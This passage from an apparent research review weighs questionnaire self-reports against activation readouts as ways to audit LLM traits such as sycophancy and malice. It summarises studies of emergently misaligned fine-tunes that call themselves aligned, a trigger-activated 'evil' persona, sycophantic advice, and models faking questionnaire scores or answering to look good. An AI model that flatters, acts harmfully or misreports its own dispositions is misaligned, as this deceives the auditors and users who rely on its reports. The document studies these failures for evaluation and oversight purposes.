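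But an auditor wants to predict how the assistant behaves when users haven't first given it a questionnaire. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, the correlation for honesty fell only to .53, but the one for sycophancy fell to −.07. This was mostly because the behavior changed. Answers about sycophancy in the two arrangements correlated at .59, while sycophantic behavior correlated at −.02. The questionnaire had evidently influenced how the model behaved afterwards, so the correlation of .47 was not evidence of a lasting trait.

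Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behavior in separate conversations. Assigning personas made the self-reports more consistent but did not restore the correlation in any of the other nine models.

The fourth task, on implicit bias, had a stable correlation in the wrong direction (−.59 in the same conversation and −.66 in separate ones). The more strongly a model expressed an intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were. Such a self-report predicts behavior, but an auditor who believed it would tend to rate the more biased models as less biased.

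For the developer, this suggests asking about specific behaviors and testing them in a fresh conversation. It also suggests that a sycophancy questionnaire will probably be of little use, even if its items are specific.

### Readouts and requested traits

The tests of readouts look much more encouraging at first. In 2025, Karny and colleagues reported the share of variation explained for each trait, or $R^2$. Its square root gives the size of the correlation, which is about .58 for hallucination, .75 for sycophancy and .95 for the best trait.

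However, these are correlations with the trait level requested in the system prompt, and nobody rated replies written under those prompts. Choosing the layer on the same prompts may also have raised the correlations somewhat. Shorter prompts gave more extreme readings than longer prompts with the same meaning, so the readings depended on more than the trait.

In the same study, 80 people each designed a chatbot and predicted its traits. Their predictions differed from the readouts on 11 of the 15 traits analyzed, and Karny and colleagues interpreted this as people misjudging their chatbots. But the study had no independent ratings of the conversations, so the readouts could equally have been wrong.

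Sun and Zhang measured the model's behavior in games. In each game, prompts that encouraged altruism raised both the projection on the altruism vector and the judge model's rating of the replies. In the Dictator Game, the model also gave away more money. This is good evidence that the readout follows behavior when a prompt changes the behavior, though Sun and Zhang report no correlation for individual replies.

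A fine-tuned assistant may behave badly without any such prompt. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a closer case, a model fine-tuned to act "evil" only when a trigger is present. Replies with larger projections on the evil vector had higher trait scores, and without the trigger both projections and scores stayed near their baseline. A readout can therefore detect a trait instilled by training. But the trigger produced a strong form of the trait, and a slight increase in flattery would be harder to detect.

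### Reading characters from their dialogue

Human ratings are a more independent standard, and Geng and colleagues had millions of them for fictional characters. Their correlation of 0.77 is between two sets of relationships among traits, such as whether warm characters also tend to be forgiving. A model could represent these relationships accurately and still misjudge a particular character's traits.

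Geng and colleagues tested this with 256 characters whose names they had not used to build the 385 trait directions. They gave the model at least 300 words of each character's quoted lines, averaged the activations over those words, and compared the result with each trait direction to get 385 readings per character. They then correlated these readings with human ratings of the character on the same traits. The median correlation was 0.33, or 0.40 when they kept only the 195 traits whose relations to other traits best matched the human data.

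The quotes contained almost no explicit trait words, so the model could not succeed just by spotting words like "brave". But some of the agreement might come from qualities that most fictional characters share, since a reading that described a typical character would match many of them moderately well. Geng and colleagues' significance test shuffled the traits, which doesn't rule this out. A better check would compare each profile with a different character's ratings.

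For about 7% of the characters, the readings correlated negatively with people's ratings across the 195 traits, because the characters' speech doesn't match their personalities. Little John, Robin Hood's companion, speaks bluntly, so his lines gave cold and self-interested readings, while people rate him as warm (a correlation of −0.51). Aladdin's clever talk made him look studious, though people see him as a spontaneous goof-off. Denny Crane, the declining lawyer in *Boston Legal*, speaks with confidence, and his lines gave focused and precise readings.

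The comparison is a little unfair because the people who rated Little John knew the story, while the model had only his lines. Someone who read only those lines might have made the same mistake. But an auditor often has the same problem. If an assistant gives harmful advice in a kind tone, a readout that tracks its tone will look reassuring.

These readings also measured characters that other people wrote. They are evidence that trait directions generalize to new text, but not that the readings match the model's own behavior.

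### What a model encodes and what it writes

A model's activations can contain information that has little effect on its replies. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, using personal problems posted on Reddit. Some human replies comforted the writer, while others challenged them or gave practical guidance. Three leading models offered supportive reassurance at least 91% of the time.

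Kumar and colleagues then tested whether the right approach to each post could be predicted from the activations of a smaller open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. They used the human reply to decide the right approach, replacing harsh or enabling advice with its constructive equivalent. They trained a linear classifier on the model's activations at the end of the prompt and tested it on posts it hadn't been trained on. Averaged over the three approaches, the classifier was right 65.4% of the time, but the model's replies took the right approach only 30.8% of the time. The gap was widest for posts that called for a challenge, where the classifier identified 75% of the posts and the model's replies offered a challenge to 5%.

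Much of this information may come from the wording of the posts, since a classifier using only the numbers assigned to the words before the first layer already reached 59.9%. A classifier's success is also no evidence that the model uses the information when it replies.

Training changed the model's behavior much more than it changed the classifier's accuracy. Fine-tuning on human replies lowered the accuracy of the model's own replies to 23.4%, while the classifier's accuracy rose slightly to 67.8%. The most successful training method raised the accuracy of the replies to 44.9%, with the classifier at 62.3%. A developer who tracked only the classifier would have missed both changes in behavior and ranked the worse version higher.

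The classifier measured which approach suits a post, which is different from a model's tendency to take that approach. A sycophancy vector read at the end of a prompt could similarly reflect the user's wish for flattery rather than the model's tendency to flatter. Taking the reading over the reply instead should help. When Kumar and colleagues had the model process the human replies, those labeled as enabling projected higher than average on a sycophancy vector.

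### Comparisons between models and within one model

Contreras's .09 and Karny and colleagues' .75 for sycophancy measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that readouts match a model's behavior much better than questionnaire scores do.

| Study | Score | Compared with | Cases compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | Self-report | Human ratings of replies | 25 models | Mean correlation .09 |
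| Kocielnik and colleagues | Self-report on sycophancy, separate conversation | Sycophantic behavior | Conditions within each of 11 models | Correlation −.07 |
| Karny and colleagues | Sycophancy readout | Level requested in the prompt | 25 prompts for one model | Correlation about .75 |
| Geng and colleagues | Readouts from dialogue | Human ratings of characters | 385 traits for each character | Median correlation .33 |
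| Kumar and colleagues | Classifier on activations | Suitable approach to a post | 1,652 posts for one model | 65.4% accuracy |

A score can track behavior within each model and still rank different models in the wrong order. Suppose three assistants each answer a sycophancy questionnaire under three system prompts. The first scores 1, 2 and 3 and flatters users in 60%, 70% and 80% of its replies. The second scores 2, 3 and 4 and flatters in 40%, 50% and 60%. The third scores 3, 4 and 5 and flatters in 20%, 30% and 40%. The correlation between score and flattery is 1 within each assistant but −1 across the three assistants' averages, because the assistants that report more sycophancy flatter less on average. An activation readout could show the same pattern, for example if each model had a different baseline.

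The range of the cases matters too. Suppose a readout equals the true trait plus unrelated noise. Then

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the trait among the cases and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the noise. Let the noise have a variance of 1. If prompts call for everything from candor to shameless flattery, the trait might have a variance of 9, and $R^2$ is 0.90. Among versions of an assistant that differ only slightly, the variance might be 0.25, and the same readout has an $R^2$ of 0.20.

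The developer wants to compare its assistant before and after fine-tuning. The two versions have different weights, so a good result from varying one model's prompts may not apply to them. Contreras's study is closer because it compared different models, but its 25 models came from 17 developers and differed in many more ways than two versions of one assistant would.

### Judge models on both sides

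Judge models can also make a score seem more accurate than it is. In Contreras's study, self-reported responsiveness correlated at .53 with judge models' ratings but at only .18 with human ratings. The length and formatting of the replies did not explain the difference. Judge models and the models they rate may share assumptions about what a responsive assistant is like, but Contreras treats the difference as only suggestive because it rests on 25 models and a single test with a $p$-value of .04.

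A judge model's assumptions can affect readouts in more ways, because a judge model often chooses the replies that define the direction. In Contreras's study, judge models' verbosity ratings correlated at .87 with word count, while people's correlated at .44. If such a judge picked the examples for a verbosity vector, the vector would largely measure length. The same judge would then rate long replies as verbose, making the readout appear to work. Sun and Zhang used one model to filter the examples, rate the replies and extract the choices from the games, and they acknowledge that this could be circular. Karny and colleagues used different models for writing and filtering, but the same model wrote the prompts for building the vectors and for testing them.

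Some uses of a judge are less risky. Taubenfeld and colleagues' judge only had to identify which of two actions a reply recommended, and it matched their labels in all 100 cases they checked. Geng and colleagues used a judge to filter replies but tested the resulting directions against human ratings. Four people also checked a sample of replies without knowing which trait the model had been told to show. Of the replies the filter kept, they saw the intended trait in 79% and its opposite in 6%.

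None of these studies tested a readout and a questionnaire against human ratings of the same models' replies. Other researchers have compared readouts with self-reports directly, but two scores can agree and both be wrong about behavior. The developer could run the missing test on its 60 fine-tuned versions by giving each one the questionnaire, collecting replies to the same ordinary messages in fresh conversations, taking readouts over those replies, and having people rate the replies for sycophancy. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 takes about 50 models. Sixty versions of one assistant would provide less evidence than 60 independent models, so the developer could detect a large difference in how well the two scores match the ratings, but probably not a small one.

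## Do activation readouts and self-reports agree with each other?

The most detailed comparison of activation readouts and self-reports covers states such as happiness, which can change from one message to the next, rather than lasting traits. The two hardly agreed, except when the activations were read as the model began answering the question. The evidence on traits consists of one table of scores for three small models and some steering experiments that are easy to misread. No one seems to have compared the two measures directly for sycophancy or malice yet.

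### Asking a model how happy it is

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared self-ratings with activation readouts of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They tested eight open models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 conversations of ten exchanges with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Sixty of the topics were everyday ones, such as preparing vegetarian meals. The other 40, such as another rejected job application, were meant to bring out particular states.

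Martorell and Bianchi built a direction for each state in much the same way as a persona vector, using system prompts that told the model to be, for example, happy or sad, but they also corrected the difference of means for variance. The directions passed two checks. When the researchers steered a model both ways along a direction, a judge model picked the intended reply 63–97% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They also told the models to reply in an extreme way, such as the happiest or saddest possible, and the readouts differed as expected for all 32 combinations of model and state.

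After every reply, Martorell and Bianchi asked the model to rate its state, such as "how happy you are right now", from 0 to 9. They computed the rating as an average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. They kept the question and answer out of the conversation, so neither could affect later turns.

The table shows how many standard deviations the rating rose when the readout rose by one. The figures are averages over the eight models, after removing the general trend across turns.

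| State | Reply before the question | Start of the answer | Start of the next ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

An auditor would want the rating to match the readout in the first column, which comes from the model's ordinary behavior, but the link between them is very weak. It was positive and statistically significant in 13 of the 32 combinations, and in those the readout explained 2.0% of the variation in the rating. For the readout at the start of the answer, the link was positive and significant in 19 combinations, where the readout explained 13.6%. Across all 32 combinations, the figures fall to 1.0% and 8.4%.

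On average, the models rated their wellbeing, interest and focus higher by the tenth turn of the conversations, while the activation readouts for all three fell.

The reading at the start of the answer comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so it may match the rating partly because it reflects the digit the model is about to write, as Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge. The earlier reading may match less closely because it came from the previous reply, while the question was about "right now". But when they asked how the model had felt while writing that reply, the link strengthened by 0.05 at most.

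### What the question does to the reading

Martorell and Bianchi measured how much the rating question itself changes the activation readout. They compared readouts at the start of the model's message when it followed the rating question and when it followed the user's real next message. The rating question shifted the readout by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the last reply, which has nothing to do with feelings, shifted it just as much.

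They describe this as a change in the model's state, but it could also be a change in what the readout measures, since they built the directions from ordinary replies but took this reading when the model was about to write a single digit. Either way, a reading taken during a questionnaire is a poor substitute for one taken during normal use.

The size of the shift varied between conversations, which changed how they ranked. A uniform shift, even of three standard deviations, would have done little harm because the ranking would have stayed the same. Readings at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50. When Martorell and Bianchi replaced the first with a reading at the start of an answer to the rating question, the correlation fell to 0.12, which means that most of the information about how the conversations differed was lost.

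Asking sometimes has a smaller effect. Martorell and Bianchi cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which asking for a model's confidence alongside a multiple-choice question barely changed its answers. But for sycophancy, Kocielnik and colleagues found that a questionnaire changed how models behaved later in the same conversation. It is safer to take readouts and give the questionnaire in separate conversations.

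A readout built from activations recorded while a model answers a questionnaire could also agree closely with the questionnaire score simply by detecting the model's answer. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, collected two kinds of activations from 14 models. Some came from the model answering "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a statement described it, and others from the model making the statement about itself. Classifiers trained on the yes-or-no activations separated the two ends of a trait perfectly on new examples in every case, compared with only 0.6% of cases for classifiers trained on the statements. Blas and colleagues attribute the perfect results to the words "Yes" and "No".

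### Ratings that follow the wrong state

The ratings had poor discriminant validity even at the start of the answer, where their link to the readouts was strongest. A rating was more closely related to the readout for its own state than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and about 8 would be expected by chance. In LLaMA 8B, the wellbeing rating rose by 0.77 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in the interest readout, but by only 0.10 for the same increase in the wellbeing readout.

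The four ratings also tended to rise and fall together (average correlation 0.23), while the readouts taken before the question did not (average correlation −0.10). Campbell and Fiske would suspect that the rating method contributes to the correlation among ratings. Part of that correlation may come from the general mood of the conversation, because a model's rating of itself was related almost as strongly to its rating of the user as to its rating of "the assistant".

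Larger models did no better at matching their ratings to their state before the question. The largest had only 27 billion weights, though, so the leading models may differ. Martorell and Bianchi also used only one wording for each question, and they ran the models in a compressed form that may have affected both scores.

These results may not apply to character traits. Someone can misjudge how irritable they are at a given moment and still know that they are an irritable person. A trait score averages over many conversations, which removes much of the momentary variation, and an auditor compares different models rather than one model at different moments. The effect of asking is more likely to apply to traits, because a personality questionnaire also interrupts the model's normal work to make it produce a number.

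### A direct comparison for traits

In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng introduced persona-vector neutrality interpolation, which turns a projection into a trait score from 0 to 100. The model answers questions under prompts that tell it to show the trait, to avoid it, or to be neutral. A judge model scores the first two groups of replies, and the average scores, $s_+$ and $s_-$, become the anchors of the scale. If $\bar h_+$, $\bar h_-$ and $\bar h_0$ are the average activations of the three groups and $v = \bar h_+ - \bar h_-$ is the persona vector, then

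$$c = \frac{(\bar h_0 - \bar h_-)\cdot v}{v \cdot v}, \qquad \hat s = s_- + c\,(s_+ - s_-)$$

The coefficient $c$ measures how far the neutral replies lie along the way from one acted persona to the other, and the method keeps $c$ between 0 and 1.

In the earlier three-number example, replies without the trait averaged (1, 1, 1) and the persona vector was (3, 4, 0). If neutral replies average (3, 2, 1), they differ from the replies without the trait by (2, 1, 0). The coefficient is then 10/25, or 0.4. With judged anchors of 10 and 90, the trait score is 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42.

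The readout is not fully independent of rated behavior, because it depends on the judge model's scores for the acted replies, though not for the neutral ones. If the acted replies had been scored 30 and 80, the same activations would have produced a score of 50.

Ma and colleagues gave three models the 50-item IPIP questionnaire and a 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO, and also had the judge model score open-ended replies. These are the results for extraversion, with the standard deviation over ten sets of prompts:

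| Model | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Judged replies | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.5 ± 9.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 | 39.3 ± 4.4 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.0 ± 11.2 | 70.8 ± 14.9 | 37.0 ± 24.9 | 60.2 ± 5.9 |

For Qwen, the readout is within 5 points of the score from the shorter questionnaire, but the two questionnaires' scores are 19 points apart. Whether the readout agrees with Qwen's self-report therefore depends on which questionnaire is used.

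The readout and the shorter questionnaire rank the three models in the same order, and the judged replies rank them in the reverse order. The match is weak evidence that readout and self-report agree, because two unrelated rankings of three models would match one time in six. The pattern also doesn't hold for other traits. For neuroticism, the readout's order matches that of the judged replies but not that of either questionnaire. All four methods rate each model as much more agreeable than neurotic, but almost any assistant would be rated that way.

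### Stable scores can still be wrong

Ma and colleagues emphasize the readout's small standard deviations, which were the lowest of the four methods for every trait in every model. This is evidence of reliability but not of validity, since a method that gave every model a score of 50 would have a standard deviation of zero.

A small spread can even mean that a method has missed a real difference, since the score should change if one set of questions draws out more extraverted replies than another. Ma and colleagues did not check the readout against human ratings or any other outside measure of the trait. Their mathematical argument for the method assumes that trait scores rise roughly in a straight line along the persona vector, which is one of the things a validity test would need to establish.

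The conditions also differed between methods. For the questionnaires, Ma and colleagues paraphrased the items, so "I have a vivid imagination" became "I can easily picture detailed scenes in my mind". For the readout and the judged replies, they used different open-ended questions about the same trait. In a second experiment, they added a line of role-play instructions to the questionnaires but rewrote the persona instructions for the other two methods. Because the spreads for questionnaires and readouts reflect different changes, their ratio doesn't show how much more reliable the readout is.

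The comparison with judged replies is fairer, because both methods used the same questions and instructions. The readout's advantage there varied by trait. It was large for extraversion, but for Qwen's agreeableness the standard deviations were nearly equal, at 0.68 for the readout and 0.69 for the judged replies.

### Why steering can move a score so much

Steering experiments seem to show much closer agreement. In *PERSONA*, BFI-44 scores changed almost linearly with steering strength, with correlations above 0.9 for most traits. The exception was the "dependable" vector, probably because the model already behaved very dependably without steering. Blas and colleagues also report roughly linear control of the Big Five.

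*PERSONA* used GPT-4o to turn the BFI-44 questionnaire's items into scenarios and GPT-4.1-mini to rate the steered model's replies. The resulting scores are therefore another model's ratings, not self-reports. They show that steering changes rated behavior, but they do not show whether the model would describe itself differently.

Steering can change real self-reports too. Frising and Balcells used it to change forced choices between statements. When Martorell and Bianchi steered their models from one end of a state to the other, the models' self-ratings changed by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, even though the readouts had explained almost none of the ordinary variation in those ratings.

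These results are compatible because steering pushes the activations much further than they normally go. Suppose a rating $r$ depends slightly on the projection $s$ and mostly on unrelated things $u$:

$$r = b\,s + u, \qquad R^2 = \frac{b^2\sigma_s^2}{b^2\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

Let $s$ and $u$ both have a standard deviation of 1, and let $b$ be 0.1. The projection then explains about 1% of the variation in the rating. In ordinary conversations, $s$ rarely moves more than 2 from its average, so it rarely changes the rating by more than 0.2 points. Steering $s$ from −10 to +10 changes the rating by 2 points. These numbers are invented, but steering shifts of this size are realistic. In LLaMA 3B, steering shifted the readout over the preceding reply by 9 to 16 times its usual standard deviation.

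The effect of steering on ratings also depends on its timing. Martorell and Bianchi steered LLaMA 3B either only before the rating question or only from the question onward. Steering beforehand barely changed the ratings for three of the four states, despite the huge shift in the readout. For the fourth, focus, it produced 29% of the full effect. Steering from the question onward produced 68–104% of the full effect across the four states. Steering therefore mostly affected how this model produced its answer. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the model was reporting a state it had been in beforehand.

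Some of the change in the ratings may have little to do with the state itself. In LLaMA 1B, at least 11 of 20 random directions changed the ratings for interest, focus and impulsivity more than the directions for those states did.

### Malice and sycophancy

No published study appears to correlate an activation readout with a questionnaire score for either trait across a set of models. The closest evidence on malice comes from steering and from models with harmful fine-tuning.

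Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, steered Llama 3.3 70B with autoencoder features related to the "Dark Triad" of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They measured self-report with a standard 27-item questionnaire and asked the model how it would act in 12 scenarios, such as whether it would report a colleague's error for its own advantage. Both scores run from 1 to 5, and higher is worse.

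| Steering | Self-report | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 1.38 |
| Features found by contrasting replies | 3.31 | 2.15 |
| Features found by searching labels | 2.96 | 1.33 |

Steering with the features chosen by their labels, such as "Narcissistic", made the model describe itself as worse but didn't change its choices in the scenarios. A readout from such a feature might track what a model reports about itself but not how it acts. However, Berg and Lulla had used the other set of features to tune the number of features and the steering strength on these same two tests, which gave the other set an advantage. The scenario answers were also ratings of hypothetical actions, so they are only slightly closer to real behavior than self-descriptions are.

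Berg and Lulla first tried to find the features by contrasting short answers such as "I strongly agree", but this gave no useful signal. They found the features when the model answered the same items in two or three sentences while playing a dark or kind persona. Bare questionnaire answers may contain too little of a trait to build a readout from.

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and asked each version whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI. Versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Versions trained on insecure code or on harmful legal or security data always chose the aligned one, although they gave at least one harmful reply in ten attempts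 to 65–97% of the test questions. An earlier study, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), found a correlation of 0.79 between self-assessed and rated harmfulness, so how well self-reports match behavior seems to depend on the training data.

In a preliminary analysis of activations, Weckauff and colleagues fitted one direction to harmful behavior and another to self-assessment. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in every version of the model. They conclude that the model represents harmful behavior and self-assessment independently, which would allow a malice readout to rise while the self-report stays low. But the directions were also nearly perpendicular in the versions whose self-reports matched their behavior, so the angle between them can't explain why the other versions' self-reports didn't match.

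There is even less evidence about sycophancy. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) compared a sycophancy direction with directions for the six traits of HEXACO, a personality model similar to the Big Five, but used no questionnaire scores. In preliminary results from small models, the sycophancy direction was closest to the one for extraversion. Rewriting the observer-rated sycophancy scale by Rehani and colleagues in the first person would give a matching self-report, but nobody appears to have tested such a self-report against a readout.

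## What does a disagreement between self-report and readout mean?

Suppose an assistant's activations lie far along a malice direction while the assistant describes itself as kind. This disagreement has at least five possible explanations, and each predicts something an auditor can check.

Training may have shaped the model's self-description separately from its conduct. Developers train assistants to call themselves helpful and harmless, and later fine-tuning on bad data could change what a model does without changing how it describes itself. If so, the self-description should stay much the same however the auditor words the question, but it might change outside the usual assistant format. *As a Language Model* (2026) reports that the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, switches a model's disclaimer voice on and off.

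The model may have no access to the state that the readout detects. If so, steering along the malice direction should change how the model behaves but not how it describes itself. The model should also predict its own behavior no better than another model given the same examples of that behavior.

The model may be answering to look good. If so, it should describe itself less favorably when the questionnaire is hard to recognize, or when all the answers are equally unflattering.

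The error may instead be in the readout. If the direction measures something other than malice, such as a theatrical style or a violent topic, raters should find the replies harmless, and a direction rebuilt from different examples should give a low reading. If the activations represent malice in someone other than the assistant, such as an angry user or a villain in a story, the reading should fall when the assistant answers neutral messages.

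More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, a model with no access to its own malice will most likely answer a question about it with the answer it learned in training.

### Models that describe what they have learned to do

Models can sometimes describe behavior that nobody has described to them. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior, such as taking risky bets, and found that the models could name it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments on open models. They trained one model to prefer gambles to smaller certain rewards, then asked it questions like "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" All of its answers fitted the training, as did 85% of answers from a model trained to write insecure code and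 56–66% from models trained to trick someone into saying a secret word.

Bozoukov and colleagues got nearly the same answers by adding a single vector to the original model's activations, so the models may not have examined themselves at all. A vector that makes "risk" a more likely choice between bets could also make it a more likely answer to a question about preferences. The vectors for risk and insecure code were not very similar, and neither worked well in place of the other, so the models don't seem to have a general ability to report what they have learned. Their self-descriptions will be accurate when the change that alters their behavior also happens to alter their answers.

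Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider cannot learn from examples. They asked models to predict features of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character or whether the reply would choose the more wealth-seeking option. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on facts about its own replies, and GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new kinds of prompts, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles swapped, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior more accurately than Llama predicted it (49.4% against 36.6%). After further fine-tuning changed GPT-4o's behavior, its predictions matched the new behavior better than the old (35.4% against 21.7%), although it had been given no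 facts about the new behavior.

This knowledge was limited. Before the special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even afterwards, they could not predict properties of longer replies, such as the sentiment of a movie review. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy. For this trait, the developer might learn as much from another model that has seen the assistant's replies as from the assistant itself.

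### Detecting a planted concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a self-report to count as introspection. The report must be accurate and must depend causally on the state it describes. That influence must not run through the model's own text, because a model that has just written threats could read them and conclude that it is hostile. Finally, the model must register the state internally before describing it. Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

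Lindsey controlled the internal state of Claude models by adding vectors for known concepts to their activations, then asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting and naming the concept about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and strength. They were also the most capable models in the study, so newer ones may do better.

A model can fail this test even if it has access to the state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) ran the test on the open model Gemma 3 27B. Removing the direction associated with refusal raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training had apparently taught the model to deny having internal states, which suppressed many correct reports.

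*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) found a similar mismatch in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The model denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its activations carried a clear signal of the injection. This signal weakened in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. These results favor trained self-description over a complete lack of access as the explanation for the denials, at least for injected concepts.

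However, an auditor needs to know what the state is, and models are worse at identifying a state than at detecting one. Even with its refusal direction removed, Gemma detected and correctly named the concept only 24.1% of the time. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models can notice an anomaly without reliably identifying it, and that their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete concepts.

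An injection is also a sudden disturbance, which may be easier to notice than a lasting trait. A model made malicious by fine-tuning has no undisturbed state to compare with its present one.

### A self-report that followed a change in character

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, by Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, tested how models describe themselves after that kind of change. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then trained each fine-tuned model again on correct answers or secure code. Including the three originals, this gave 15 models.

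The harmfulness score is based on ten replies to each of 320 provocative prompts. GPT-4.1 scored the replies, and only the most harmful reply to each prompt counted. The intentions score is based on the models' choices between options such as reducing harm and accepting it. For the self-assessment score, the models said whether they were harmless or harmful in four ways: choosing a word, giving a rating, giving a number, and answering an unrelated question in whichever of two languages stood for their choice. All three scores run from 0 to 1, and the original models scored close to zero on each.

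| Training | Harmful replies | Harmful intentions | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The models' self-assessed harmfulness rose and fell with their actual harmfulness. Across the 15 models, harmful replies correlated at 0.79 with self-assessment and at 0.90 with stated intentions. A benign self-description is therefore some evidence of benign behavior, at least in this family of models.

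But in the trivia models, retraining improved the models' self-descriptions more than their behavior. Self-assessed harmfulness fell by about three quarters, while harmful replies fell by only about 40%. The full-size model recovered well on both measures, with its harmfulness falling from 0.80 to 0.18. The mini and nano versions kept giving harmful replies while describing themselves as much less harmful. An auditor who relied on self-report would have concluded too early that these two versions were repaired.

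Self-reports also varied with the question format. The trivia models described themselves as most harmful when choosing between two words and least harmful when giving a number. On a questionnaire about moral values, the trivia models' answers moved away from the original models' answers and then back, while the code models' answers showed no consistent pattern.

The correlations come from versions of only three models, and those versions varied widely in harmfulness, so we can learn little from them about how well self-reports track small changes. Vaugrante and colleagues also recorded no activations. They acknowledge that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without examining anything.

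Weckauff and colleagues suggest that a model that has adopted a malicious character may call itself malicious simply because that fits the character. Its self-report would then be correct without the model having any access to its internal states. The self-report would be wrong if the model took on a character that does harm and calls itself good, which is how their models trained on insecure code behaved.

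### Answering to look good

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, each in a fresh conversation. Models gave more socially desirable answers when the batches were larger. GPT-4's trait scores moved by an average of 0.82 points on a five-point scale, or 1.20 human standard deviations, between batches of one item and batches of 20. Its neuroticism score, for example, fell from 2.87 to 2.02.

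GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five items over 90% of the time. When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was completing such a survey, its answers became more desirable even when each prompt contained only one item.

A habit of agreeing with statements can explain only part of the shift. The shift averaged 0.76 points when all the items were forward-keyed and 0.37 when all were reversed. The habit should affect the two versions in opposite directions, so averaging the two shifts gives a rough estimate of 0.57 points for the part it can't explain.

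But answers to isolated items are not necessarily more honest. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026), four older models answered health questionnaires as a random member of the public. Showing all the items together made the answers significantly more desirable in 14 of 16 comparisons. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27, but 17.5 would be a strange score for a random member of the public. O'Malley suggests that models may tend to choose middle answers when they see an item alone. GPT-4's single-item scores in the 2024 study were also near the middle, from 2.87 to 3.64. Some of the apparent bias could therefore be a change from noncommittal to definite answers, although that doesn't explain why telling GPT-4 about the survey had the same effect.

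Models can fake their scores. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to aim for a target score when answering items from four well-known questionnaires. GPT-5 missed the target by an average of 0.10 points, while random answers would miss by about 2. One of the questionnaires measures the Dark Triad, so the most obvious published test for malice may already be in models' training data.

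Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, found a way to limit faking. Nine models played 50 personas and answered a Big Five questionnaire twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. When the models rated each statement separately, the second set of scores was significantly more desirable for all 45 combinations of model and trait. When they compared two statements of equal desirability, only four combinations showed a significant shift. However, the scores from these comparisons matched the personas' assigned traits somewhat less well.

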